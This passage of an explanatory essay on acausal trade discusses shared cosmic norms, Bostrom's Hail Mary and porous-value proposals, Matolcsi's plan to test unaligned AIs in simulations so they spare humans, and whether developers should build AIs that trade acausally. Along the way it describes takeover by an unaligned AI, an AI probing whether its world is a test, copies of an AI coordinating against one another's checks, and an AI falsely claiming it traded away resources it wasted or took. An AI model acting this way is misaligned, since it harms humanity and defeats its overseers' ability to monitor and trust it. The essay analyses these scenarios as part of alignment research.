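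The experiment also doesn't test whether independent minds would discover the same norms, because the prompts told the models what kind of norms to consider. *Dialogue* is closer to this question. It is a debate about whether recent language models have learned a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept that many kinds of mind would form because it captures a real pattern in the world. But even complete agreement among language models would be weak evidence about aliens, since the models all learned from human writing.

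### Whether norms remove the need to know values

Norms reduce what A must know about any one partner. If A and B both follow a rule against needless damage, A does not need to learn that B wants music. But A must still know what counts as damage, and to make something that most reasoners would endorse, A must know what they value. A therefore has to identify the values of the population instead of each partner's, and can hope that individual peculiarities matter less at that scale.

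Consent norms seem to go further, because someone who asks permission can let the other person judge what is good for them. But A can't ask B anything, so such norms can mainly govern how A treats beings in its own universe, which helps B only if B cares about those beings. Consent norms also don't settle whose boundaries count. For example, humans who wouldn't enter a neighbour's house uninvited routinely cut through the skin of animals.

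A must also have some reason to expect a benefit from obeying a norm. If the norm directs half of everyone's resources to something A doesn't value, A loses 2.93 by obeying it, no matter how many others obey. A's obedience must also be good enough evidence that others obey, as with the shared contract discussed earlier.

### Why norms might converge

Very different minds may converge on similar norms because they face similar problems. Any civilisation of separate beings must deal with trespass, deception and conflict. A can perhaps predict such a civilisation's solutions without simulating it in detail, much as an economist can predict how a market will respond to a shortage without modelling every shopper.

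Critics reply that human moral philosophy reflects human circumstances. Most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we have never considered, and a norm against spirals would then be as common as one against theft. Economists have also observed many markets, whereas we have observed only one civilisation that developed moral philosophy. Critics also argue that boundaries on Earth often survive because people can retaliate when others cross them, and that the threat of retaliation would not protect a weak civilisation from a much stronger one.

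Payor's lemma does not settle the dispute, because its proof works for any statement x and so could support a norm against spirals as easily as one against violence. The lemma shows how agents with the right dispositions can reach agreement, but not why they would have those dispositions towards the same norm. Boundaries are a plausible focal point, though nobody has yet produced a convincing mathematical model in which they emerge as one.

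### Norms that are bad for humans

Norms that are common in the multiverse may be bad for us. If most civilisations lose control of the AI systems they build, those systems' goals could influence the norms more than the goals of evolved creatures do. Humans would have very little say in norms weighted by power. Other civilisations might also consider us too primitive to protect, or see our treatment of animals as proof that we don't respect boundaries ourselves.

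Supporters of acausal normalcy reply that most existing species want to keep existing, so they would not agree to norms that forbid it. This makes a norm of universal self-destruction less likely, but a species can want to survive and still want to displace its neighbours. Supporters also expect norms to give civilisations time to reflect, because nobody wants to be bound by rules they could not have discovered in time. They encourage people to consider whether they want such norms to influence them at all.

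Fear of someone stronger might also restrain powerful civilisations, as in Oesterheld's example, but Bostrom points out that better-informed civilisations may lose such prudential reasons. He argues that we would have reasons to respect cosmic norms, but stronger reasons could still lead us to refuse a terrible one.

### How the approach compares with ECL

| | Separate deal | ECL | Shared norms |
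|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of values | What B wants | What correlated agents tend to want | What most reasoners would endorse or tolerate |
| Link between choices | A and B predict each other | A's choice is evidence about others' choices | A's obedience is evidence that others obey |
| Terms to settle | The size of each gift | How much weight each set of values gets | Which norms apply and whom they protect |
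| Main weakness | Neither can examine the other | Correlated agents may mostly share A's values | Different minds may settle on different norms |

ECL can require A to spend half its universe on music, while a norm of restraint leaves A free to plant forests almost everywhere. A can therefore justify following the norm on much weaker evidence, but it also stands to gain much less. The two approaches overlap when ECL agents adopt general resolutions, such as Finnveden's suggestion to avoid seriously harming others' values. An agent who accepts ECL can treat such a norm as the least demanding part of its cooperation, and give up more for others only where it has better evidence about what they want and how they choose.

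## Proposals to make an unaligned AI behave better through such trades

An AI is *unaligned* if its goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. The standard example is an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Such an AI has no reason to spare humans, but agents elsewhere might give it one. Bostrom has suggested building AI systems that distant agents can influence by offering little in return. Other writers have suggested that humans who keep control of AI in some worlds could reward AIs that take over in others if those AIs let people live.

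### The Hail Mary approach

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) starts from the gap between the goals we can program into an AI and the goals we would want it to have. We could probably program an AI to calculate as many digits of π as possible, but a superintelligence with that goal would be dangerous. We would prefer it to carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer, but nobody knows how to program that.

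The "Hail Mary", named after a desperate long pass in American football, is a fallback proposal. It would give the AI the goal of following the lead of other superintelligences in the multiverse, in the hope that some have values close to ours.

In the original version, the AI copies the physical structures it thinks alien superintelligences build. Its programmers would have to define what counts as a good copy. To us, a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure might give the opposite result. The programmers would also have to express space, time and matter in code.

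In another version, the AI works out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do. It imagines a message appearing in front of one of them, describing our AI's situation and asking for a program to run, then runs the program it expects the alien to choose. No alien sees the message, so none of them needs a reason to respond. An alien AI might know how to write a program that serves the values of whichever civilisation runs it, but it might also choose a program that serves only itself. The programmers would need to specify how to recognise a superintelligence within the AI's model of the world, how to question it, and what it means to ask it a question hypothetically.

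In a simpler version, the AI looks for beacons that aliens have actually built to attract AIs like ours. Aliens would build them to gain influence, but they know too little about us to help particular people on Earth. They might also waste enormous resources trying to outdo each other's beacons.

### Porous values

Bostrom's own version uses acausal trade. A value is *porous* if it concerns a very large region but takes few resources to satisfy in any one part of it. For example, our AI might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't make cookies in distant regions, but an alien superintelligence there could make one with almost no resources. In exchange, our AI would let the aliens influence what it does here. They could have it look after the people around it, even though they know nothing about those people.

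Programmers could add this value to whatever main goal the AI has. If U₁ is how well the AI achieves its main goal (assumed not to be negative) and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, Bostrom suggests

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

The weight γ determines how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that makes the AI value them even when U₁ is zero.

Suppose the main goal turns out to be paperclips, the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If cookies from 1% of alien AIs raise U₂ from 0 to 0.01, they multiply the value of the AI's paperclips by 1.001. It would therefore give up as much as a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, for them. (Bostrom gives 10⁹, which is ten times what his formula implies.)

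Most of this would not go to humans. But if aliens capture 1% of the 10⁸ galaxies, 1% of those aliens care about humans, and this concern has 1% of the influence among them, humans would still get 100 galaxies. This resembles the earlier case in which A wanted one small forest in B's universe to survive, because each side asks for something the other can provide by giving up very little.

The cookie is hard to choose. Programmers must be able to describe it and superintelligences must be able to guess it, but other civilisations at our level must not be able to guess it, because they might make cookies without being able to offer anything else. It should also be something that aliens wouldn't make by accident. Aliens wouldn't have to guess right the first time, since a superintelligence could make a septillion different files with few resources.

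Bostrom explains why human DNA would be a poor choice, even though only AIs from civilisations like ours could find it and those AIs may be likelier to share our values. In a small universe, nobody else has our DNA. A universe big enough to contain other species with our DNA would also contain AIs that want almost every other possible genome. An alien AI of any origin could then make nearly any genome and find a trading partner that wanted it.

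The programmers also have to decide which cookies count. The table lists the problems Bostrom identifies and his remedies.

| Problem | Remedy | What programmers must define |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI counts regions and superintelligence is very rare, trade hardly changes U₂ | Count the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie | A superintelligence |
| Aliens copy themselves to gain more influence | Count only those that arose independently | Independent origin |
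| So many aliens make cookies that each one's reward barely covers the cost | Count only the closest ones | A measure of closeness |
| Other AIs want the same cookie, so aliens make it whether or not ours pays | Count only cookies made in order to trade with our AI | What aliens would have made if our AI had wanted something else |

These remedies make the proposal much harder to carry out. It was attractive mainly because it might need only simple concepts, but the remedy in the last row requires programmers to define a counterfactual about the motives of alien minds. Counting only AIs that arose independently also gives aliens a reason to prevent new AIs from arising.

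The proposal also depends on the AI's decision theory. A porous value gives the AI something to want from distant agents, but an AI that reasons causally would still keep all its galaxies. Programmers who had failed to specify human values would still have to get the decision theory right. Bostrom acknowledges that the proposal works only if acausal trade tends towards general cooperation. He replies that a good future may depend on that tendency even if nobody tries a Hail Mary.

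### Utility diversification

Bostrom also suggests giving an AI a mixture of several plausible goals instead of relying on one. He compares this to giving it a mixture of starting beliefs so that it doesn't rule out an important truth. Some human values need only modest resources, and a superintelligence might control billions of galaxies. Making sure the AI gives our values some weight may therefore matter more than making sure it gives no weight to anything else.

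Suppose we want the world to contain duck-like things, but are unsure whether that means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like ducks. If we pick one meaning at random, there is a 50% chance that everything the AI makes is worthless. If we include both, the AI might design something that walks and quacks like a duck nearly as well as possible. The case for including both is weaker for people who think twice as many happy minds are always twice as good, because any resources spent on other goals are a loss to them.

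This does not require any distant agent to respond. Programmers must specify the candidate goals and choose carefully how to combine them, because an AI that simply adds two linear goals may put all its resources into whichever yields more per unit. Bostrom's formula reduces this risk by setting an upper limit on one goal's value and multiplying it by the other's.

Diversification fails if every candidate misses what we care about, and it can do harm if one is cruel. Diversification also doesn't help define a difficult concept. Bostrom notes that the AI in his example would probably not make any ducks.

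### A bargain for human survival

The other proposal does not require anyone to program the unaligned AI in a particular way. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly mentions it as "anthropic capture". A 2025 forum post about "karma tests" in simulations extended the idea to strong agents in general, who would have a reason to protect weaker ones.

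Matolcsi's version has four steps:

1. In some worlds, humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and settle much of the reachable universe.
2. They simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.
3. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does. It passes the test if it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs and otherwise leaves people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
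4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

An AI that has really taken over can't be sure it is not in one of these tests, so it has a reason to pass. It must commit itself by changing its code before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a test, so that the commitment is already in place if it later discovers that its world is real.

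Matolcsi published the proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and conclude that civilisations like ours make such plans. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) had also addressed unfriendly AIs directly, giving them practical reasons not to exterminate humanity.

### The price of sparing Earth

Let c be the AI's credence that it is being tested, k the amount it gives up by sparing humans, and R the reward. If it spares them, it gains R if it is in a test and loses k if it is not. It should therefore spare them when cR > (1 − c)k, which is equivalent to c > k/(k + R). If the reward is ten planets and the AI gives up one by sparing humans, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

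Humans could raise c by running more simulations, but this wouldn't make the bargain cheaper. Suppose humans keep control in a share p of worlds like ours, and run N tests in each. The AI should then compare pNR with (1 − p)k. Only the total payment NR matters, and it must exceed

k(1 − p)/p.

A million tests with a reward of ten planets each are therefore worth the same to the AI as one test with a reward of ten million planets. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that maximises expected value. He still prefers many tests, because the odds of being in a simulation might influence an AI that reasons differently.

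Sparing humanity may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. If the fastest way to expand into space is to turn Earth into a factory that humans couldn't survive, sparing them would delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that a one-year delay would forfeit about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens who are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million.

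The table shows the total payment at which the AI would be indifferent between sparing humans and killing them.

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | Payment if sparing humans costs one planet | Payment if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | One hundred-millionth of the universe |
| 10% | 9 planets | Nine hundred-millionths |
| 1% | 99 planets | About one millionth |
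| One in a million | About a million planets | About 1% |
| One in a billion | About a billion planets | About ten universes |

In the first row, very few people would have to take part. As Matolcsi points out, if eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own enough to cover a year's delay. In the last row, humans in a winning world couldn't cover the delay even if they gave away everything.

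An AI that mainly wants to survive, or to complete a limited task, might agree to more, because it has little use for the whole universe. Matolcsi would ask it to build a successor that shares human goals, hand over power, and keep only some protection for itself. In tests, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared humans would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25% chance. But such an AI might instead conquer the universe and run its own simulations, in which every copy of itself survives. Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to assess that strategy.

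### Whether humans win in enough worlds

Matolcsi was replying to a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, who argued that decision theory would not save us from an unaligned AI. Both agree that humans can't fool a superintelligence with simulations run on today's computers, get half the universe by offering less than half in return, or compensate an AI with resources it has just given them. Matolcsi's proposal avoids these problems because the compensation comes from worlds where humans won without the AI's help.

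Soares mainly doubts that there are enough of those worlds. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the Everett branches that start from today, because the outcome may be nearly settled already, even if we don't know which way. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humans keep control in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². By Soares's estimate, the humans in those branches would then struggle to buy a single star for the humans in the others, even if they spent everything they had.

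Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that split from ours after today. Any civilisation similar enough to ours might make the same plan, including those in branches that separated from ours 200 years ago. Soares replied that these more distant civilisations would care less about us and would have far more failed civilisations to rescue. But a larger number of failures isn't a problem if the number of successes grows in proportion, because the amount each successful civilisation has to give up depends only on the ratio of failures to successes.

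Matolcsi and another commenter also argued that Soares's own career implies a higher chance of success. If his work lowers the risk by one part in ten billion, then the tiny chance events that determined whether he was born must be able to change humanity's odds by about that much, which is vastly more than one part in 4 × 10²². Soares answered that he had chosen 75 as the point at which the trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate. His best guess was still that saving a doomed Earth today would take more than 75 lucky events, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

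The argument from his career is a good reply to the extreme figure, but it doesn't establish that humans would have enough to offer in the bargain. If they keep control in one branch in ten billion, they could compensate the AI for a planet but not for a year's delay, which would require about a hundred universes.

The AI's estimate of p also matters, and an AI that has just taken over may think humans never had much chance. Matolcsi suggests simulating civilisations less competent than ours, so that an AI in a badly run world can't infer that humans fail everywhere. He also considers tampering with simulated AIs' reasoning to make them underestimate p, though he is not sure this would be ethical.

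### Whether the winners would pay

Once humans have won, they gain nothing by keeping their side of the trade. Matolcsi worries that his future self, safe and a million years old, will decide that ten planets are too much to give up for people in other worlds, so he wants to commit himself now.

Commenters on his post doubted that he could. One compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Another commenter answered that people who want to fill the universe with as much value as possible would consider even that share a serious loss.

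The winners are in the same position as A when it learned that its universe was the rich one. An updateless agent hands over what it promised, but one that updates on its victory keeps everything, unless it acts out of kindness or to keep its word. So if the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winners will hand over what they promised, they have to promise twice as much.

However, not everyone has to agree, because a small minority could give up part of its own share if the universe's new owners let people spend their resources as they like. Many people would also want to rescue others for reasons unrelated to trade. The plan is more likely to fail if the new owners have adopted a single set of values that favours using every planet as efficiently as possible.

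### Rival bidders and nearby aliens

Other AIs could also offer trades. Soares imagined an AI in another failed world offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last one into staples. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that victorious AIs could run their own simulations, which would reward young AIs for ignoring humans. If AIs usually win, they could run many more of these simulations than humans could.

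Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with what must be given up in the trade itself. An AI with linear values wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one elsewhere, but many humans would give up far more than a planet to save Earth. This reply is strong against rivals who want as much as possible of one thing, but weaker against rivals who, like us, have a modest wish that matters a great deal to them, such as a monument on every world.

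Soares also thought that the winners wouldn't know which AIs to pay. Some unaligned AIs might want paperclips and others gold obelisks, so any one of them could expect only a fraction of the payment. Simulations solve this problem because the winners can see what each simulated AI wants and pay it in that. If paperclip maximisers make up 1% of the AIs that take over, they also make up about 1% of the AIs in accurate simulations, so the 1% cancels out when a paperclip maximiser compares its chances of being simulated and being real.

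Soares made a related argument that the winners could imagine far more failed civilisations than exist, and would waste most of their payments on imaginary ones. He withdrew it after a private discussion in which he and Matolcsi tried to agree on a bet for judges to settle. He accepted that an AI should take the deal if it can't tell the simulations from real cases and if AIs with its goals end up controlling more resources overall.

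Soares still maintained that the proposal reduces to "sale to local aliens". Aliens who met the AI could openly buy its surviving humans, or stored copies of their minds, instead of secretly testing it. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to preserve something to sell. Soares thinks this description gives a better idea of what to expect, since the humans' fate would depend on what the buyers wanted them for. Matolcsi would still run some simulations, to protect humans in places where the AI finds no friendly aliens nearby.

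### Whether the AI can tell that its world is real

The AI could test whether its world is simulated by building much cleverer successors, colonising space, or running calculations that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Under Matolcsi's rules, the AI therefore fails if it runs such tests before it has changed its code. He thinks the simulators could interfere with an AI's sensors and even its thoughts. If software were not convincing enough, they could let life evolve on real planets with fake stars in the sky.

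Whether the plan still works if the AI can tell that its world is real depends on the AI's decision theory. A causal reasoner spares humans only while it thinks it might be in a test, so the plan would fail. An updateless AI would still spare them, as part of a policy that gains it planets elsewhere. An evidential reasoner that values paperclips everywhere might also spare them, because its restraint is evidence that its simulated counterparts also show restraint and are rewarded.

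An AI could also be unsure whether it is in a simulation without caring what human simulators want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replied that the successful descendants of a species like ours would have an obvious motive to simulate this moment in history. If several kinds of simulator seemed equally likely and wanted different things, their demands might cancel out, like those of opposed trading partners. Bostrom noted in 2014 that a paperclip maximiser's design might also lead it to discount the possibility that it is in a simulation.

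Soares also objected that creating many simulated copies of an AI can amount to a threat if the AI cares how its copies fare. He thinks sensible agents ignore threats, because giving in invites more of them. To avoid making such a threat, Matolcsi designed the plan so that every simulated AI should end up glad it exists, and even those that fail should usually get a computer to run on.

### Survival on these terms

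The bargain would not prevent the AI from taking over, and might do little to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi proposes reducing the reward according to how many people the AI killed, but no penalty measured in planets would outweigh even a slightly better chance of winning the whole universe. An AI that accepted the bargain might still use nuclear weapons if they made its victory more likely.

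Those who survived would keep one planet, and an AI would decide when to intervene in their affairs. The AI might also find a way to meet the terms using fewer resources. Matolcsi would give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept their minds running as software, if those minds were still conscious. Some people would regard that as survival, and others as extinction followed by the creation of replicas.

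Rescuing people in one world also means giving up more in another. For someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, trading ten planets for one is a bad deal. Matolcsi supports the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, though he still regards the loss of the rest of the universe as a tragedy.

Finally, the simulations might contain conscious beings who could suffer. Matolcsi proposes that actors or unconscious replicas play the humans, or that simulated people who suffered get an afterlife that makes them glad to have lived. The AI can't always be an unconscious replica, because a conscious AI that took over a real world could then conclude that it was not in a test. The simulators must therefore be willing to create AIs that can suffer, but Matolcsi rules out creating any that could never be glad to exist. An AI of that kind could then work out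 that its world was real and that no reward was coming.

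## Whether to build AI systems that trade acausally

Suppose A is a civilisation about to hand its 100 units to an AI that shares its love of forests. Before the AI starts work, A must decide whether to let it spend 50 of those units on music for B's sake. Human developers may one day face the same choice, and they would have to make it while they still controlled the AI.

### What a trading AI could gain

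Humans are badly placed to make these trades themselves because they have seen the values of only one civilisation and cannot simulate or prove much about anyone else. Oesterheld would therefore rather have an AI work out the compromise than have humans write one into it. Oesterheld's *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* adds that acausal reasoning may matter more to AIs than to other agents, because others can read and copy an AI's code.

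The gains from acausal trade could be large, from 41% for A in an even split with a certain partner to a thousandfold in Forethought's example of a shared good. An AI that reasons causally would forgo these gains, perhaps permanently, because it would have no reason to change its decision theory for partners it cannot affect.

Advocates of ECL describe three ways humanity could lose the chance to practice it. An AI with other goals might take over and ignore ECL, or the people in charge of an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. An AI with the right goals might also reason badly about a subject so unlike anything in its training. Acting now matters most if capable minds don't all reach the same view of decision theory, because if they do, later generations will reach that view whatever anyone does this decade.

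A civilisation's serious attempt to build a cooperative AI is also evidence that similar civilisations are trying to build one. Civilisation A can then benefit from those that succeed, even if its own attempt fails.

Oesterheld argues that an AI's original goals matter even if trade leads all the traders to serve the same compromise. Suppose m equally powerful civilisations each build a trading AI. Without trade, each civilisation sets all the goals of one AI. With trade, each sets 1/m of the goals of m AIs, which is the same total influence, plus any gains from trade. A civilisation that gives its AI the wrong goals loses its influence over the compromise. Oesterheld isn't certain of this, because AIs that all wanted paperclips might still give some weight to the species that once held power.

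### Whether to benefit the values of distant AIs

Many of the trading partners may be AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden asks what would change if human decisions were correlated with these AIs' decisions. Such a correlation would give humans a reason to help the AIs.

Taking evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) into account would make an AI takeover on Earth slightly less bad, because the AI might pursue values that distant cooperators share. Finnveden doubts that this would halve the importance of preventing a takeover. He would be surprised if a random AI's values deserved more than half the weight of our own, and many AIs may have no interest in ECL or in distant places. Other kinds of human extinction would also become slightly less bad, since aliens could use some of the space that humans left empty. The two changes therefore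 partly cancel for someone choosing which risk to work on.

Developers might also try to influence what an AI would want if they failed to align it, so that distant AIs would approve. Finnveden finds it very hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm.

Oesterheld favours cooperating with AIs, although he accepts that their choices may be much less correlated with ours than those of evolved minds are. A superintelligence might also know human psychology so well that it would learn nothing new about us from its own choice. He replies that it would probably learn about superrationality first, and should commit to cooperating at that point. This requires the AI to understand the argument before it learns how minds like ours choose.

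Developers can benefit distant civilisations without knowing exactly who they are. They could avoid making an AI spiteful or unwilling to compromise, for example, or keep it from making rash early commitments. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much more such work matters if ECL is right. Let f be the average overlap between our values and another civilisation's, from 0 to 1. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilisation is worth f times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. ECL multiplies this by

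1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (b/a),

where a is our average correlation with other civilisations, weighted by how far they share our values, and b is the average weighted by how far they don't.

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and b/a about one third, which gives a multiplier of about 2.5. Benefits to a random civilisation would then count for 45% as much as benefits to our own values. He calls these numbers terrible and suggests a range of 1.5 to 10 for the multiplier. If the critics are right that correlated agents mostly share values, the multiplier will be near the bottom of that range, since a b/a of one tenth gives about 1.5. Including distant misaligned AIs would at most double the value of this work, because Finnveden doubts that they outnumber evolved civilisations and thinks the case for a correlation with them is weaker.

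Cooperative dispositions could matter even in an AI that escapes human control. The EA Forum post *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests that developers might still be able to make such an AI "a nice acausal citizen". An AI that accepted ECL might also spare humans, perhaps leaving them a solar system, but Finnveden points out that it would do so only if distant agents cared specifically about preserving civilisations like ours.

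### Open problems in decision theory

The direct way to build an AI that trades acausally is to give it a decision theory that recommends such trade. One critic argues that researchers are unlikely to solve decision theory well enough, or soon enough, for anyone to rely on a human-specified theory. The critic would prefer to make the AI philosophically competent and let it work out the right decision theory before making such important decisions. An advocate of ECL agrees with much of this and admits to having no great ideas for making AIs cooperate this way.

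The critic's point is strong because a mistake could be as permanent as the one advocates fear. An AI with a crude version of EDT might treat symptoms as causes, and an updateless AI might honour a policy that its makers would have rejected. Answers may also come slowly, since ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to the centre's *Overview* of work on the subject.

### Conflicts with the people an AI serves

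If A's AI splits its resources and no forests appear elsewhere, A is left with 7.1 instead of 10. Nobody could check B's universe to discover the loss. An AI that wasted resources, or took them for itself, could claim that it had traded them for forests somewhere else, and its owners couldn't refute this. One sceptic suspects that agents "trading" with partners who don't exist may vastly outnumber the real traders.

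An AI's owners gain nothing from even a successful acausal trade if they care only about what happens in their own part of the universe. Distant partners may also dislike what the AI's users do. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding aliens who make art but also kill or enslave trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Many outsiders would condemn that civilisation, and they might also condemn humans for their treatment of animals. An AI that gave weight to those outsiders' views might restrict farming that its users wanted to continue.

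Acausal cooperation between copies of the same AI can also be a problem. Developers sometimes want copies to act independently, for example when one checks another's work. Copies that reason superrationally might coordinate without exchanging messages, and their choices would be far more strongly correlated than A's and B's. A developer therefore can't easily make an AI willing to trade with other universes without also affecting how it treats its own copies.

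In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger identify a similar problem for AIs that care only about the present moment. Such an AI should have no reason to give anything up for its later self. But if it reasons superrationally, its generosity to its successors is evidence that its predecessors were generous to it. This resembles Oesterheld's donation ladder, with moments in time instead of people. An AI restricted to short-term goals may therefore still make sacrifices for the future.

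### Threats from distant agents

An AI that responds to benefits distant agents might provide could also respond to their threats. For example, A's threat to make noise left B worse off than if neither had considered trade.

People disagree about how great the danger is. One person guessed that extortion would affect no more than 5% of usable resources and that trade would add value equal to about 10% of our universe's. They were wildly uncertain about both figures. Another was less optimistic about commitment races, and worried that an unaligned AI from Earth would join in manipulating vulnerable AIs elsewhere.

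The optimist proposed a simple safeguard. The AI would commit only to acting as though it had always made commitments the right way, once it understands what that way is. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Conditional commitments can prevent an AI from overlooking basic contingencies, but each agent has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's. Two careful agents could therefore still make incompatible demands.

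### Beliefs that distant agents could steer

Distant agents might also influence an AI through its beliefs. The *universal prior* is an idealised way of assigning starting probabilities, and researchers often use it as a model of ideal prediction. It gives some weight to every program that could have generated the observations so far and, like the measure proposed for the mathematical multiverse, favours short ones.

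Some short programs describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior. They could then produce data that match a reasoner's observations until some important moment, then differ in a way that benefits the inhabitants. If their universe had enough weight in the prior, the reasoner would expect the future they had chosen. For example, A's AI might come to believe that only a universe full of music can prevent a disaster.

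This is the worry that the universal prior is *malign*. Oesterheld mentions a version called "probable environment hacking" and infers that agents whose value systems allow it may control more resources than one would otherwise expect. A ban on acausal trade would not protect an AI, since a causal reasoner also acts on its beliefs. But an AI that thinks at length about distant agents gives them more reason to target it.

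The argument is much less convincing for AIs that people could build. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and an AI with limited computing power may never consider hypotheses that contain whole civilisations. The manipulators would also have to work out what the AI observes, and ordinary physical laws would offer a more direct explanation of the same observations. Still, nobody has shown how closely an AI can approximate ideal prediction before the problem appears.

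### What each design would cost

A developer could make an AI disposed to trade acausally, either by giving it a suitable decision theory or by making it serve a compromise among cooperators. Oesterheld thinks the compromise might be no harder to specify than human values, since "superrational cooperator" may be a simpler category than "human". But he warns that if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is wrong, such an AI would serve aliens and get nothing in return.

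A developer could instead forbid acausal trade. One suggestion is to build an AI that plans only for the world it considers most likely. This fails if the AI decides it is probably in a simulation. A ban need not prevent ordinary cooperation, because causal reasoners can also cooperate by reading each other's code, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes.

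The remaining choices are to confine the AI to narrow or short-term goals, or to preserve the option of trading and decide later. Finnveden is inclined to defer most of these questions and suggests that it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about acausal trade until they and we are more competent. That would guard against learning too much too soon and against rash commitments, but developers would need to study the subject themselves to know what to keep from the AI.

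| Design | Cost if acausal trade is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Build it in | Exposure to threats, and to mistakes in the chosen theory | Resources given away for nothing |
| Forbid it | The gains from trade, perhaps permanently | Little, unless the ban distorts other reasoning |
| Confine the AI | The gains for as long as the confinement lasts | The benefits of a more capable AI |
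| Preserve the option | Delay, and any gains lost through early mistakes | Time spent on reflection, and waste if it reaches the wrong answer |

The two-universe example suggests when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose A sees a 30% chance that B will match its choice perfectly and a 70% chance that it will get nothing back. An AI built to split gives A an average of 9.2, while a ban gives it 10. If A instead leaves the decision to successors who have an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, and B's successors reach the same answer if the trade is real, A's average rises to about 10.6.

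The advantage depends on how good the successors' judgment is. At 30% confidence, they must be right more than 62% of the time to do better than a ban. At 10%, they must be right more than 86% of the time. These figures leave out threats and the losses from delay, both of which would raise the required accuracy. Preserving the option is therefore the best of the four choices only if the developer can also expect the later decision to be careful.

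No AI developer appears to have published a specification in 2025 or 2026 that covers whether its models should trade acausally. Without such guidance, a model's attitude to these trades depends on training done for other purposes. In the cosmic host experiment, models from different companies responded quite differently to the same instructions.
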